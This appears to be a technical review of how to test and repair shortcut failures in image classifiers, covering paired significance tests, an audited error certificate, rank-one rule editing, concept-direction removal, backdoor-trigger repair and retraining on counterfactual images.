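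Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. When Alavi averages it over training runs, the result can be lower than every group's own average accuracy, because a different group may be the worst in each run.

The share of the gap to perfect performance that a repair closes is

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

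For plain accuracy on a fixed set of images, the share of the gap to 100% that a repair closes equals the share of errors it corrects. Gao and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.6% to 91.2%, which closed 18.6 of the 27.4 missing points and so corrected 68% of the errors. The measure is useful for scores that are not counts of errors, such as worst-group accuracy. It can mislead when a perfect score is out of reach. On Alavi's photographs of cats and dogs with four shortcuts, retraining the whole network raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 71.3%, which closed 71% of the gap to 100%. But a network that used only the animals could reach about 73%, and the repair closed 98% of the gap to that level.

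### How many test images are enough

Gao and colleagues used 50 images for each failure description, which is a small test. For the model that made 20 errors on 50 images before the repair and 10 after it, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 28% to 54% before and 11% to 33% after. The intervals overlap, but that alone does not show that the repair had no effect.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is not a proper test, though. If the two results came from separate sets of 50 images, the standard tests would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the repair had no effect on accuracy. Because both models classified the same images, McNemar's test is better. It uses only the images whose outcome changed, since images that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about the difference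 between them. If the repair had left accuracy unchanged, each of these outcomes would be equally likely to have changed in either direction.

A net gain of ten images can arise in several ways:

| Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.099 |

In the top row, the repair changed the outcome for ten images, all from wrong to right. In the bottom row, it corrected every original error but introduced ten new ones, and the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak. The total errors before and after the repair are the same in both rows, so the owner should record the outcome for every image to tell these cases apart.

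The number of images needed also depends on how many the repair corrects and how many it breaks. Suppose the repair really corrects 24% of images and breaks 4%, so that errors fall from 40% to 20%. A paired test then needs about 53 images for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, while a comparison of two separate sets needs about 82 images in each. The two confidence intervals stop overlapping at about 85. Smaller effects need many more images, and a repair that corrects 12% and breaks 4% needs almost 200 even with a paired test.

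Testing for regressions usually takes more images than testing for improvements, because the owner wants to rule out a small loss. If 50 images show no regressions, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images with no regressions.

None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. The paired test evaluates only one repaired model, and repeating the repair with a different random seed gives a different model. Alavi ran an automated repair three times from start to finish on UrbanCars, a set of car photographs with two shortcuts, and got worst-group accuracies of 64.8%, 74.4% and 76.8%. More test images would not have narrowed that spread, so a claim about a repair method needs several runs.

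### An audited certificate

When the owner has a program that edits the suspect features, it is possible to put an upper limit on the model's error on edited images. Alavi derives one that holds for any kind of model. Suppose there are τ types of edit, such as changing the background or toggling a watermark. An automatic validator accepts or rejects each edited image, and some of the accepted ones are false accepts. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the error rate on any mixture of ordinary images and validly edited ones is at most

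e + a + the largest value, over edit types, of (c + b) / (1 − d).

- e is the error rate measured on n ordinary labelled images, and a = √(ln(3/α) / 2n) allows for the chance that these images were unusually easy.
- c is the share of accepted edits of one type that change the model's prediction. Measuring it needs no labels. With m edits of each type, b = √(ln(3τ/α) / 2m) is the matching allowance for chance.
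- d is an upper limit on the false-accept rate for that type of edit. To find it, someone inspects a random sample of accepted edits and counts those that changed the true label.

A model can be wrong about a validly edited image only if it was wrong about the original or the edit changed its prediction. Its error on validly edited images is therefore at most its error on the originals plus the share of valid edits that change the prediction. The owner cannot measure that share directly because some accepted edits are invalid. In the worst case, all the changed predictions come from valid edits, so the formula divides the share of accepted edits that change the prediction by 1 − d, the share of accepted edits that are valid. For example, if 4% of accepted edits change the prediction and 10% are false accepts, at most 4/90, or 4.4%, of valid edits change the prediction.

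For the cat and dog networks, Alavi used 1,000 ordinary images, 1,000 edits of each of four types, and an audit of 50 edits per type that found no bad ones. At 95% confidence, a is about 0.045, b about 0.052 and d about 0.104. The average limit on the error rate was 40.3%, and the average error on edited test images was 26.8%. The two allowances for chance account for about ten of the 13.6 points between these averages.

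On Waterbirds with a watermark added, the limit held in all 20 cases that Alavi checked, but it was 7.8% to 8.9% where the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. A limit four or five times the measured error can rule out a very high error rate, but it cannot help choose between two good repairs. Some of the gap looks avoidable, because the allowances a and b use a general inequality that does not get tighter when the error rate is low. If none of 1,000 edits changed the prediction, b would still add 5.2 percentage points, whereas an exact limit for a count of zero would add about half a point. Alavi uses an exact limit for the audit but not for a or b.

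The certificate also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The images have to be independent of both the model and the choice of edits, which rules out images used to find the shortcuts. Alavi therefore split the validation images in half, used one half to find shortcuts and the other for the certificate, and ran a new audit. The validator also has to accept edits without regard to the content of the image. In Alavi's extreme example, the validator accepts edits only of images that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never change a prediction. The error on accepted edits is then 100%, while the formula gives roughly the error on ordinary images. Finally, the audit has to be free of mistakes. Alavi knew the true content of images assembled by a program, but used another model to audit images made by a generative editor, where the guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy.

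Even when all the conditions are met, the certificate covers only the listed edits, one at a time. It gives no limit for images in which the background and the watermark have both changed, or for shortcuts that no edit changes. It also doesn't cover a group in which the shortcut always points to the wrong label. For example, an edit that picks a background at random gives the bird a matching one about half the time, so an average error of 8% could mean 16% on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

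The training data alone cannot show which feature is the shortcut, so it would be unfair to blame the certificate for missing unknown shortcuts. Alavi also proves how much depends on which feature is treated as the shortcut. For any classifier, on images where bird and background conflict, its accuracy when the bird is the core feature and its accuracy when the background is add up to 100%.

### Patch sets and probe sets

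For language models, there may be no program that can edit the suspect feature, and often only one failure is known. Gu and colleagues designed their tests for this case. They repair the model using a single example, the patch set, and then test it on two probe sets, which share no examples with the patch set or with each other. One probe set contains related examples, where the repair should have an effect, and measures generalisation. The other contains unrelated examples, where the repair should have no effect, and measures specificity.

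Gu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 450 short programming examples in 15 categories, such as assignment, loops and calls to a particular library. Each category has one token that the model ranks first and three possible desired tokens, with ten examples for each desired token. In the assignment examples, the model's first choice is an equals sign and the desired token might be a plus sign. After patching the model on one example, they test it on the nine others in that category with the same desired token, and on 14 examples from other categories. They repeat this for all 450 examples and average the results.

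For each probe set, they measure the change in accuracy and the average absolute change in the gap between the probabilities of the model's first choice and the desired token. They want large changes on the related set and small ones on the unrelated set. The gap measure doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank, so it has to be read together with the accuracy.

Using two probe sets helps detect a patch that makes the model produce plus signs everywhere, since it would do very well on the related examples but fail on the unrelated ones. But the related examples have the same wrong token and the same right token as the patched one, so passing on them is comparable to passing on fresh examples from the same class. The unrelated examples come from other kinds of code, so neither probe set seems to contain examples where an equals sign is correct, which is where a patch that favours plus signs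 would most likely do harm. A third probe set of ordinary assignments would detect that harm.

### Searching again

All the tests so far look for failures that someone has described. The remaining check is to run the original search again on the repaired model, with no assumptions about what it will find. One reason is that a repair can expose a hidden weakness. In one of Alavi's training runs on the cat and dog photographs, the original network hardly used a faint striped pattern, so changing the pattern moved its margin by only 0.08. After a repair covered the three other shortcuts, the same change moved the margin by 2.97, and only the second round of searching found this. Gao and colleagues suggest that several rounds could do better than their single one.

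Finding a failure in the second round shows that the model has a problem, which can then be described and tested. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the search may have been weak. In Gao and colleagues' study, 40 people with training in machine learning searched three strong models for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. Although the models were equally flawed in both conditions, people found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that could not adapt to earlier failures. Twelve people found two or more distinct kinds of failure with the full tool, and only one did with the limited version.

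Automated searches can miss large problems too. Alavi trained a network to edit images in any way that would change a classifier's output, and gave it a validator that made no mistakes. The network found no significant edits in one run on Waterbirds and one on UrbanCars. Yet swapping the background changed 13% of the classifier's predictions on Waterbirds and 23% on UrbanCars.

When a search finds no failures in the repaired model, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the same search finds failures elsewhere. The owner can measure this by giving the same searchers equal time with the original model, preferably without telling them which model is which. If they quickly find the old failure in the original and find nothing in the repaired model, that is good evidence that the old failure is gone, or at least much harder to find. It is weaker evidence about other failures, because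 the search has not been shown to find those. The search also doesn't give a failure rate. If 1,000 images drawn at random from the model's intended use contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but that estimate doesn't apply to a targeted search, because its images aren't drawn at random.

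## Rewriting one rule inside a classifier

An owner who knows that a classifier misreads one concept, such as snow on a road, can sometimes repair the classifier by changing the weights of a single layer. Each edit took Santurkar and colleagues a little over a minute. They adapted the method from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), who changed rules inside image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. One edit to a generator of church pictures replaced many of the domes with trees.

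### From a pair of images to a new rule

Both groups treat a layer of the network as a memory. At each position in an image, the layer turns a list of numbers describing what is there, called the key, into another list, called the value. It uses the same weights at every position of every image, so changing its response to one wooden wheel changes its response to all wooden wheels, whether on cars or scooters.

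To repair the failure on wooden wheels, the owner starts with a counterfactual pair: an image of the car with ordinary wheels and a copy with wooden ones. The owner marks the wheel area to make a mask and runs both images through the network up to the chosen layer.

The key, k\*, is the layer's input at the wheel's position in the altered image, where the wheel is wooden. The value, v\*, is the layer's output at the same position in the original image, where the wheel is ordinary. The edit changes the layer's weights so that k\* produces v\*. Later layers then receive the same numbers for a wooden wheel as for an ordinary one, so they need no change.

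### The rank-one update

For a layer that only multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the requirement is W′k\* = v\*, where W′ is the new matrix. Many matrices satisfy this, and most of them would ruin everything else the layer does. Bau and colleagues choose the one that disturbs the layer's existing associations least. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys from ordinary images, and V the matrix of their values. The new weights then solve

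minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*.

With Λ as the multiplier for the constraint, the solution satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. The old weights already fit the ordinary keys as well as possible, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The added matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Its parts do different jobs:

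- C records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from heavily used directions.
- C⁻¹k\* determines which inputs the edit affects. The output for any key k moves by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹k\* and k.
- Λ determines what the edit adds to the output, with one number for each output feature. The constraint fixes it at (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

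A wheel covers several positions, so it supplies several keys. Santurkar and colleagues replace k\* with d, the main direction that these keys share (their top eigenvector), and write the update as W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ. Bau and colleagues instead use d for the whole product C⁻¹k\*.

An example with two numbers per key shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer passes every key through unchanged. Suppose the ordinary keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), which makes C equal to diag(4, 1). The new concept has the key (0.6, 0.8) and should have the value (1, 0), so the output for this key has to change by (0.4, −0.8).

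Here C⁻¹k\* is (0.15, 0.8), and its dot product with k\* is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. Any other key (a, b) receives the same correction multiplied by (0.15a + 0.8b) / 0.73. Without C, the multiplier is 0.6a + 0.8b.

| Key | Share of the correction with C | Share without C |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the new concept | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), common in ordinary images | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1), rare in ordinary images | 1.10 | 0.80 |

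Including C cuts the side effect on the common key by about two thirds but increases it on the rare key, which now moves further than the concept itself. Including C is still better on average, because the total squared disturbance over the five ordinary keys falls by a third. But the edit protects inputs in proportion to how common they are in the data behind C, so an owner who cares about small groups should check them specifically.

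Real layers also normalise their output and set negative numbers to zero, so no formula gives Λ. Both groups keep the direction C⁻¹d fixed and search for Λ by gradient descent. ResNet-family networks also contain connections that carry a signal around a group of layers and could cancel the edit. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer before such a connection rejoins, and treat the connection as part of that layer's output.

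When Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires, an edit constrained to a fixed direction changed 92% of the dome pixels and scored 0.02 for unwanted changes elsewhere, on a scale of perceptual difference. Training the same layer without the constraint changed 81% of the dome pixels and scored 0.29. When adding smiles to faces, the unconstrained version produced more smiles (91% of faces against 84%) but again caused far more unwanted changes. Santurkar and colleagues found that edits of classifiers corrected many fewer errors without the rank restriction, probably because a full weight matrix can memorise a few examples.

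### Snow, iPods and wooden wheels

The snow experiment used VGG16, an older image network, trained on ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues took one ImageNet picture of a police van, marked the road by hand and replaced it with a snow texture. They then edited the network to treat snowy road as road. To test the edit, they searched the photo site Flickr for real photos of vehicles and traffic lights on snowy roads. They found about 20 photos for each of six classes other than police van, such as fire truck and school bus, and nine photos of traffic lights.

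The edit lowered the error rate across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same altered picture did not help, whether it trained one layer or that layer and all later ones. The edit also caused a net loss of three correct answers on the 246 ordinary test images that contain snow. Because the snow in the edit was synthetic and the snow in the test was real, the lower error rate is good evidence that the repair generalized beyond its example, though the test set is small.

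In the second experiment, they reproduced Goh and colleagues' attack on CLIP with the "iPod" label. They photographed six objects, including a teapot, a mug and a wine bottle, first plain, then with a blank label, and then with the handwritten word. The blank label did no harm. They edited CLIP to treat the word as blank paper, once using a photograph of the labelled teapot and once using an ImageNet picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed across it.

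Both edits corrected every error. The can-opener result is more interesting because an edit made from typed text on one object worked for handwriting on others. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected most of the errors, but unlike the edited model, the fine-tuned model tended to answer "teapot", the label of the training picture, and got worse at recognising real iPods.

Santurkar and colleagues tested no word other than "iPod". Their edit stopped CLIP from calling the tested objects iPods when a label said so, but nobody knows whether it had any effect on a label reading "pizza". The edit may have reduced CLIP's general tendency to classify objects by their handwritten labels, or it may have changed only the response to the word "iPod". A few more photographs, with other words on the labels, would have settled the question.

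The large suite covered many more concepts, which Santurkar and colleagues altered with the same restyling programs that they used to find failures. The eight styles included wooden, snowy and covered in graffiti. They kept only concepts that mattered to the model, meaning those that appeared in at least a fifth of the images in each of at least three classes and lowered accuracy on each of those classes by at least 15 points when altered. They did this for two networks trained on ImageNet and two trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. Each edit used three or ten pairs, all from one class.

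With only three pairs, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points in classes not used for the edit. The gain extended to versions of the style absent from the pairs, such as other wooden textures. Fine-tuning usually did more harm than good in the other classes, and using more examples or allowing a larger drop in overall accuracy often made this worse.

Fine-tuning, however, used only the altered images from one class and their label, while editing also used the original images, which show how the network should represent the altered concept. The experiment shows that editing makes better use of examples from a single class. It does not compare editing with fine-tuning on examples from several classes.

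### How much the choice of settings matters

For the synthetic suite, Santurkar and colleagues tuned their edits on a validation set that included the other classes. For VGG16, they used it to choose among 20 combinations of layer, step size and number of steps. A model owner with a single picture of a police van has no such set, so the claim that edits carry over to other classes depends partly on data that many users would lack.

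The appendices suggest that the validation set gave editing only modest help. Edits to later layers of VGG16 corrected more errors, both in the class used for the edit and in the others, so an owner could pick the last layer without validation. That check covered only two styles and used ten pairs per edit. The snow and iPod experiments used the last layer and the same 20,000 steps throughout. Tuning directly on the test photographs would reportedly have given similar results. Fine-tuning still did harm in other classes, even with the same validation set.

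But they never ran the whole suite with one fixed setting, so the 20-point figure is probably somewhat higher than an owner without validation images would get. The fixed setting for the snow experiment was not fully independent either, because it came from the same suite, which included snow as a style.

The appendices also report, surprisingly, that edits worked better when the method ignored the mask and matched keys to values over the whole image. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the unaltered parts of the image then limit the edit, because the layer must still give its old output there. Their snow and iPod edits both left the mask out, so marking the concept seems unnecessary.

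A smaller concern is that they computed C from the whole ImageNet test set, including the 246 snow images they then used for the regression check. The edit had, in effect, already minimised its disturbance of those images. They are half a percent of the set, so the advantage is probably slight, but an owner should compute C from images not used for testing.

### When the concept is real evidence

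A rule edit applies to every image in which the concept appears, so it causes problems for classes that depend on the concept for good reason. Snow is a distraction when classifying a fire truck, for example, but useful evidence for skis. Santurkar and colleagues say that the snow edit may be unsuitable if the data has classes for which snow is essential.

Their synthetic suite cannot show how bad this gets, because they excluded by hand any pairing in which the concept was essential to the class, such as "dog" in pictures of poodles. The exclusion was reasonable, since nobody can expect a model to tell breeds apart once every dog looks like graffiti.

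They did limit the damage by accepting only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 points, and they made no edit when none qualified. On ImageNet, 0.25 points is 125 of the 50,000 test images. Each class has 50, so an edit could reduce accuracy to zero on two classes and still pass. In the iPod experiment, they rightly measured accuracy separately on real iPods, the class most likely to suffer.

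Before editing a rule, a model's owner should list the classes that the concept is evidence for and test each one separately. If the list is long, a rule edit is a poor way to repair the failure.

### Removing a concept direction

A simpler method related to rule editing removes a concept from the network's features without replacing it. Researchers developed it to deal with models' use of shortcuts, which they call Clever Hans behaviour after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.

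Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the method, projective class artifact compensation or P-ClArC, in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The owner first gathers images of one class, some with the shortcut and some without it, for instance horses with and without a watermark. Using a single class keeps the difference between the two sets from including the difference between classes. From the features of these images the owner computes a vector v of length one, the concept direction, which points from "no watermark" to "watermark". A new layer then replaces each list of features a with

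a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz,

where z is the average of the features of images without the shortcut. The first term deletes whatever a contains along v, and the second fills the gap with the amount typical of a clean image. After that, every image looks to the later layers as if it had no watermark.

This is very close to the rank-one edit. If the next step in the network multiplies by W, the operation is equivalent to replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ and adding a constant. The change again has rank one, but the row vector is v, with no C⁻¹ to protect other inputs. In the worked example, leaving out C raised the side effect on the common key from 0.21 to 0.60. We should expect similar damage here whenever the shortcut's direction overlaps with a core feature.

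*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found this damage when it tested P-ClArC with an ordinary concept direction and with one adjusted to be at right angles to the directions of other concepts. The ordinary direction gave slightly better accuracy on images with the shortcut inserted, but accuracy on clean images fell significantly. The adjusted direction did less harm. Delzer and Bender add that the method applies the same projection to every class, so it cannot keep a concept for the classes that need it. They also warn that any further training should leave the layers before the projection frozen, because the network could otherwise learn to represent the shortcut in a new direction and undo the repair.

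If the owner has images labelled for the presence of the shortcut, the computation above gives the direction. If not, the owner can look for candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the classifier's features as combinations of a few items from a long list. Some of these items correspond to things people can name. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), on artefacts in medical images, notes that a person still has to decide which candidates represent the artefact. This review takes work, but it also guards against a wrong choice, which would delete evidence that a diagnosis needs.

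Two recent variants intervene elsewhere. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats images with the shortcut as a hidden subclass and removes it by changing a single weight, with adjustable suppression strength. It reports results as good as or better than those of leading methods. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) cleans the images instead of changing the model. It learns a set of building blocks from the data, scores each by how much it overlaps the artefact, and deletes those with the highest scores. On test images where the artefact no longer predicted the label, accuracy peaked after 1.0% to 5.8% of the blocks were deleted, depending on the artefact. When individual pixels flagged by an explanation method were deleted instead, accuracy peaked at 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels. The scoring requires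 knowing where in the image the artefact lies, so this approach suits a signature in a corner better than a change of background.

### Editing and removal on the same failures

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, compared rank-one editing, P-ClArC and fine-tuning on shortcuts they had planted. In one experiment they gave a network a backdoor by adding a small trigger pattern to some training images and labelling those images with the wrong class. The trained network then chose that class for almost any image with the trigger. To repair it, they paired clean images with copies containing the trigger and edited the network so that the trigger produced the clean image's values.

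They also tested whether an owner can choose which layer to edit without a validation set. Their method measures how much each layer contributes to the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images, and estimates how much editing that layer would reduce the difference. It edits the most promising layer, checks the result and chooses again, until the difference is small enough or accuracy has dropped too far.

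| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
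| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Editing with one clean image worked better than either alternative with 20. Choosing which layers to edit helped much less than editing itself. With one image on ImageNet, choosing the layers reduced attack success from 3.01% to 1.61% but lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points. The last layer seems a sensible default here too, although Yang, Akhtar and colleagues stress that no fixed layer is best for every failure.

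The repair also worked for triggers in other positions. After an edit based on one image with the trigger at the bottom right, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time with the trigger in that position and 9% to 9.5% of the time in three others, down from more than 99% before the edit. The training data included triggers in all these positions, so this shows transfer to familiar variants of the failure.

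A second experiment added a pattern to some training images of one class, so that the pattern became a shortcut. Before any repair, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images of that class was 94.4% without the pattern and 100% with it. A good repair should remove this difference without changing the accuracy on images without the pattern. Editing with 20 images gave 94.3% without the pattern and 94.4% with it. P-ClArC gave 16.9% and 17.1%, so it would look successful if only the gap between the two accuracies were reported, but it had made the network almost unable to recognise the class. The network had learned the pattern as a sign of the class, and the directions representing the two probably overlapped so much that deleting the pattern's direction also deleted most of the class's.

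The only test on a natural shortcut used photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions but never beside malignant ones. Before the edit, accuracy was 61.5% on lesions without a patch and 87.5% on those with one. After the edit, which used ten cleaned images, accuracy was 61.0% without a patch and 62.5% with one. The model no longer benefited from the patch, but it did not get better at classifying the lesions themselves. The figures don't cover malignant lesions with a patch beside them, which is the case that could hurt a patient.

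Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that rank-one editing suits planted shortcuts better than new environments such as snowy roads. In their experiments, the network had trained on both the clean and the altered images, so it already had the right response and the edit only had to redirect the trigger to it. One reason they give for new concepts being harder is that a new concept's key may point partly in a direction that ordinary keys never use, about which C holds no information.

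That reason seems weak, at least for a linear layer. If ordinary keys in the worked example hardly used the second direction, so that C was diag(4, 0.01), the common key would receive only 0.002 of the correction instead of 0.21. A concept in a direction that nothing else uses should be the easiest to rewrite without side effects, provided the program that inverts C does not discard that direction.

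Their other reason is more convincing. One example gives a noisy estimate of the key for an unfamiliar concept, and the estimate improves only with more examples. This fits Santurkar and colleagues' finding that edits generally corrected more errors as the number of pairs increased. The snow edit shows that one pair can be enough to help, and the 2026 experiments don't contradict that, since none of them introduces a concept that was new to the network.

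### Newer kinds of network

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, but many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested ten editing methods on errors made by one such model, ViT-B/16. The misclassified images included 2,354 natural photographs, sorted into 16 kinds of confusion such as volleyballs taken for basketballs, and 1,952 generated images with unusual styles or lighting.

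They edited the model using one misclassified image and its correct label at a time. Then they tested it on the other images in the same group and on 2,071 unrelated images on which the model had been nearly undecided. The unrelated images are a stricter test for regressions than ordinary test images, most of which are so easy that an edit is unlikely to change the model's prediction.

Nearly every method corrected the single error. None corrected most of the rest of the group without changing predictions on the unrelated images, and methods that did well at one tended to do badly at the other. ROME, a rank-one method developed for editing facts in language models, was among the weaker performers. It solves the same kind of constrained least-squares problem as Bau and colleagues' method, but Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that it transfers poorly to vision transformers.

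This is weaker evidence about rule editing than it might seem, because a label identifies the picture as a volleyball but doesn't show which part of it misled the model, as a counterfactual pair does. Yang, Huang and colleagues object that the method of Santurkar and colleagues requires this kind of information, namely the concept, where it is in the image and what it should be mapped to. Their own method works without it, by training a second network to select a small share of the model's weights and then fine-tuning those weights on the failed image. Of the methods they compared, it best balanced correcting related images with protecting unrelated ones, and it improved with two or three failures of the same kind. But selecting fewer weights still protected unrelated images better while correcting fewer related ones.

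The difficulty has persisted in models that answer questions about images. *ReasonEdit* (2026) tests whether correcting one answer also helps with new questions that depend on the same reasoning, and finds that earlier editing methods barely improved on the unedited model. Fine-tuning did worse. It corrected 64% of 857 errors by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, but lowered the model's score on questions with the same rationale from 0.74 to 0.27. Its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 0.36, where an unedited model scores 1. *ReasonEdit*'s own method adds a person's explanation to each correction and does considerably better on related questions. As with the counterfactual pair, the improvement seems to come from including information about why the answer was wrong.

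### How the correction methods compare

Delzer and Bender independently compared methods for removing shortcuts under conditions closer to those in a hospital than in a benchmark. Training data was scarce, the shortcut was very strong, and the validation data contained it too. They tested P-ClArC and two other methods based on explanations of the model's decisions against two established methods, which reweight groups or refit the last layer. The explanation-based methods generally did better.

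All but one of the methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and these are seldom available in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore tested the methods both with correct labels and with labels from an automatic tool that clusters images by which pixels influenced the decision. The tool worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or when very few images lacked it. Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation set held so few images from the rare groups. The rule-editing suite has the same weak point, but its ample validation set hid the problem.

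The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, the one that needs no group labels. It generates edited images that show what the model is relying on and trains the model on them, without removing anything from the network's features.

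## Training on images and texts that change only the suspect feature

Counterfactual knowledge distillation belongs to a larger family of repairs that change the training data and then train the model as usual. Alavi's toy model, which weights each feature by its log-odds, shows why this can work. If an editor gives every training bird a random background, the background matches the bird only half the time, so the background's weight falls from 2.9 to zero and it no longer affects the prediction. The bird's weight stays the same, provided that the edits didn't change the bird.

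### Making the data and retraining

The procedure has six steps: write the edit, produce the examples, remove the bad ones, mix the rest with the original data, retrain, and test.

The written edit should specify what changes, what it changes to and what must stay the same, as in "Replace the background with a random land or water scene and keep the bird." If every image instead gets the edit "Swap land for water and water for land," the background will match the bird only 5% of the time, and the model can learn the reverse rule.

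Real photographs carry no traces of editing, and a search of a large collection can find hundreds of examples in an afternoon. But they do not form counterfactual pairs, because a real gull in a forest also differs from a real gull at sea in its pose, the light and its distance from the camera. Gao and colleagues warn that their collection covers everyday scenes well but may not suit medical or satellite images. Cutting a bird out and pasting it onto another scene gives a nearly exact pair, though this requires an outline of the bird. An image generator can change features that cannot be cut out, such as a facial expression, but less reliably.

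The examples also need labels. For a classifier, the search phrase usually supplies them, since pictures found for "banana on kitchen countertop" show bananas. For a model that draws boxes around objects or writes captions, marking an output as wrong does not supply the correct one, so someone has to draw the box or write the caption before training.

A filter, usually another model that answers questions about each image, then removes examples whose correct label has changed. A person should inspect a sample of the examples it keeps.

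The number of examples to add depends on how much of the training data supports the shortcut. In the toy model, giving half the images a random background still leaves the background matching the label in 72.5% of images, and its weight is 0.97, a third of the original. Alavi therefore edits every training image. If the failure involves only a few unusual scenes, a few hundred new pictures may be enough.

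Fine-tuning from the existing weights takes the least compute of the options that retrain the whole network, but the network may forget things that the new examples do not cover. Gao and colleagues saw no drop in ImageNet performance with a very large network, but they expect smaller ones to be more vulnerable, and suggest adding original data or averaging the old and new weights. Starting again from the pre-trained weights takes more compute, and the new network will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the repair. Refitting only the last layer takes the least compute of all and suits readout failures.

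One can also add a consistency penalty, a term in the loss that grows when the model's predictions for an image and its edited copy differ. On Alavi's three benchmarks with exact cut-and-paste edits, the penalty changed worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point. When one edit in ten replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. The penalty presumably does harm here because it pushes the network to give the same answer for a gull and for the woodland bird that replaced it. Leaving it out is the safer default until an audit has shown that the edits are clean.

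The last step is to run the tests that any repair needs, including a comparison with a model trained on the same number of ordinary new examples.

### Searching for photographs of the failure

Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a search tool that supplies both the failures and the repair data. CLIP turns the user's phrase into a list of numbers, and the tool fetches the images whose lists are closest to it. Once the user has marked some of these images as failures, the tool blends the numbers of up to three of them with those of the phrase, so the next batch resembles both. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts the likely failures first. When the user runs out of ideas, a language model generates new phrases based on the ones that have exposed the most failures.

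Fine-tuning on 600 of these images raised accuracy on fresh failures by 18.6 points, or by 13.9 when the fresh images came from Google. These gains were 8.7 and 7.7 points larger than those from fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same classes. The advantage of training on failures therefore carried over to the Google images almost fully, and most of the drop was in the part of the gain that any new pictures would have given. The advantage was smaller on the five shifted datasets, where ordinary pictures gave 4.1 of the 6 points gained on the repaired classes.

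Training on real images of a failure can also create a new shortcut. The original model tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen countertop. Training it on countertop pictures that all show bananas could make it predict "banana" there instead, so Gao and colleagues included microwaves in kitchens among their control descriptions. Accuracy on the controls did not fall.

### Generating the missing photographs

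Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, replaced the person in this loop with other models. ChatGPT listed unlikely backgrounds for each ImageNet class, such as a jungle for a Siberian husky. CLIP then matched each misclassified image with the background on the list that fit it best. For each class, the image generator Stable Diffusion drew the object against the backgrounds matched most often. They then refitted the classifier's last layer on 30 ordinary images per class plus the generated ones, which counted half as much in the loss.

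They tested this on 40 networks. For each one, they collected its errors on 30,000 ImageNet images, used half of the errors to choose the backgrounds and kept the other half for testing. After the repair, ResNet-50 classified 34.4% of the first half and 27.2% of the second half correctly. When the repair used pictures generated from the class name alone, it got 10.7% of the second half right. The 16.5-point difference between those two second-half scores is a better estimate of what the backgrounds contributed than the 27.2% alone, because the original network got every test image wrong and its score could only go up. The paper's headline gain is about 21%, but DenseNet-121 gained 15.9% and several self-supervised networks gained about 13%.

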